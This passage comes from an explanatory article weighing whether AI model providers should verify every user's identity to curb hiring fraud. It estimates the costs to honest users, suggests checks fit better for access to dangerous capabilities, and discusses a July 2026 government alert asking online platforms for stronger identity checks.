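- **Worth the cost:** Almost certainly not. In the earlier example of a billion users, 10,000 of them fraudulent, a provider would collect about 100,000 documents from honest people for each fraudster. If 10.5% of genuine users failed, as with one product in the government test, about 105 million honest people would have to try again or lose access.

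Universal checks might pass the test for a different purpose, such as controlling access to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The harm would be far greater than from hiring fraud, and the provider could check only people who wanted that capability.

The governments behind the July 2026 alert asked companies that operate online platforms for stronger identity checks. The FBI's copy describes these as platforms for employment, procurement and contracting, and doesn't name model providers. Identity checks make more sense there than at model providers, because clients on a freelance site rely on the identity attached to the account. A worker could verify a ChatGPT account under one name and use it to write a résumé under another.
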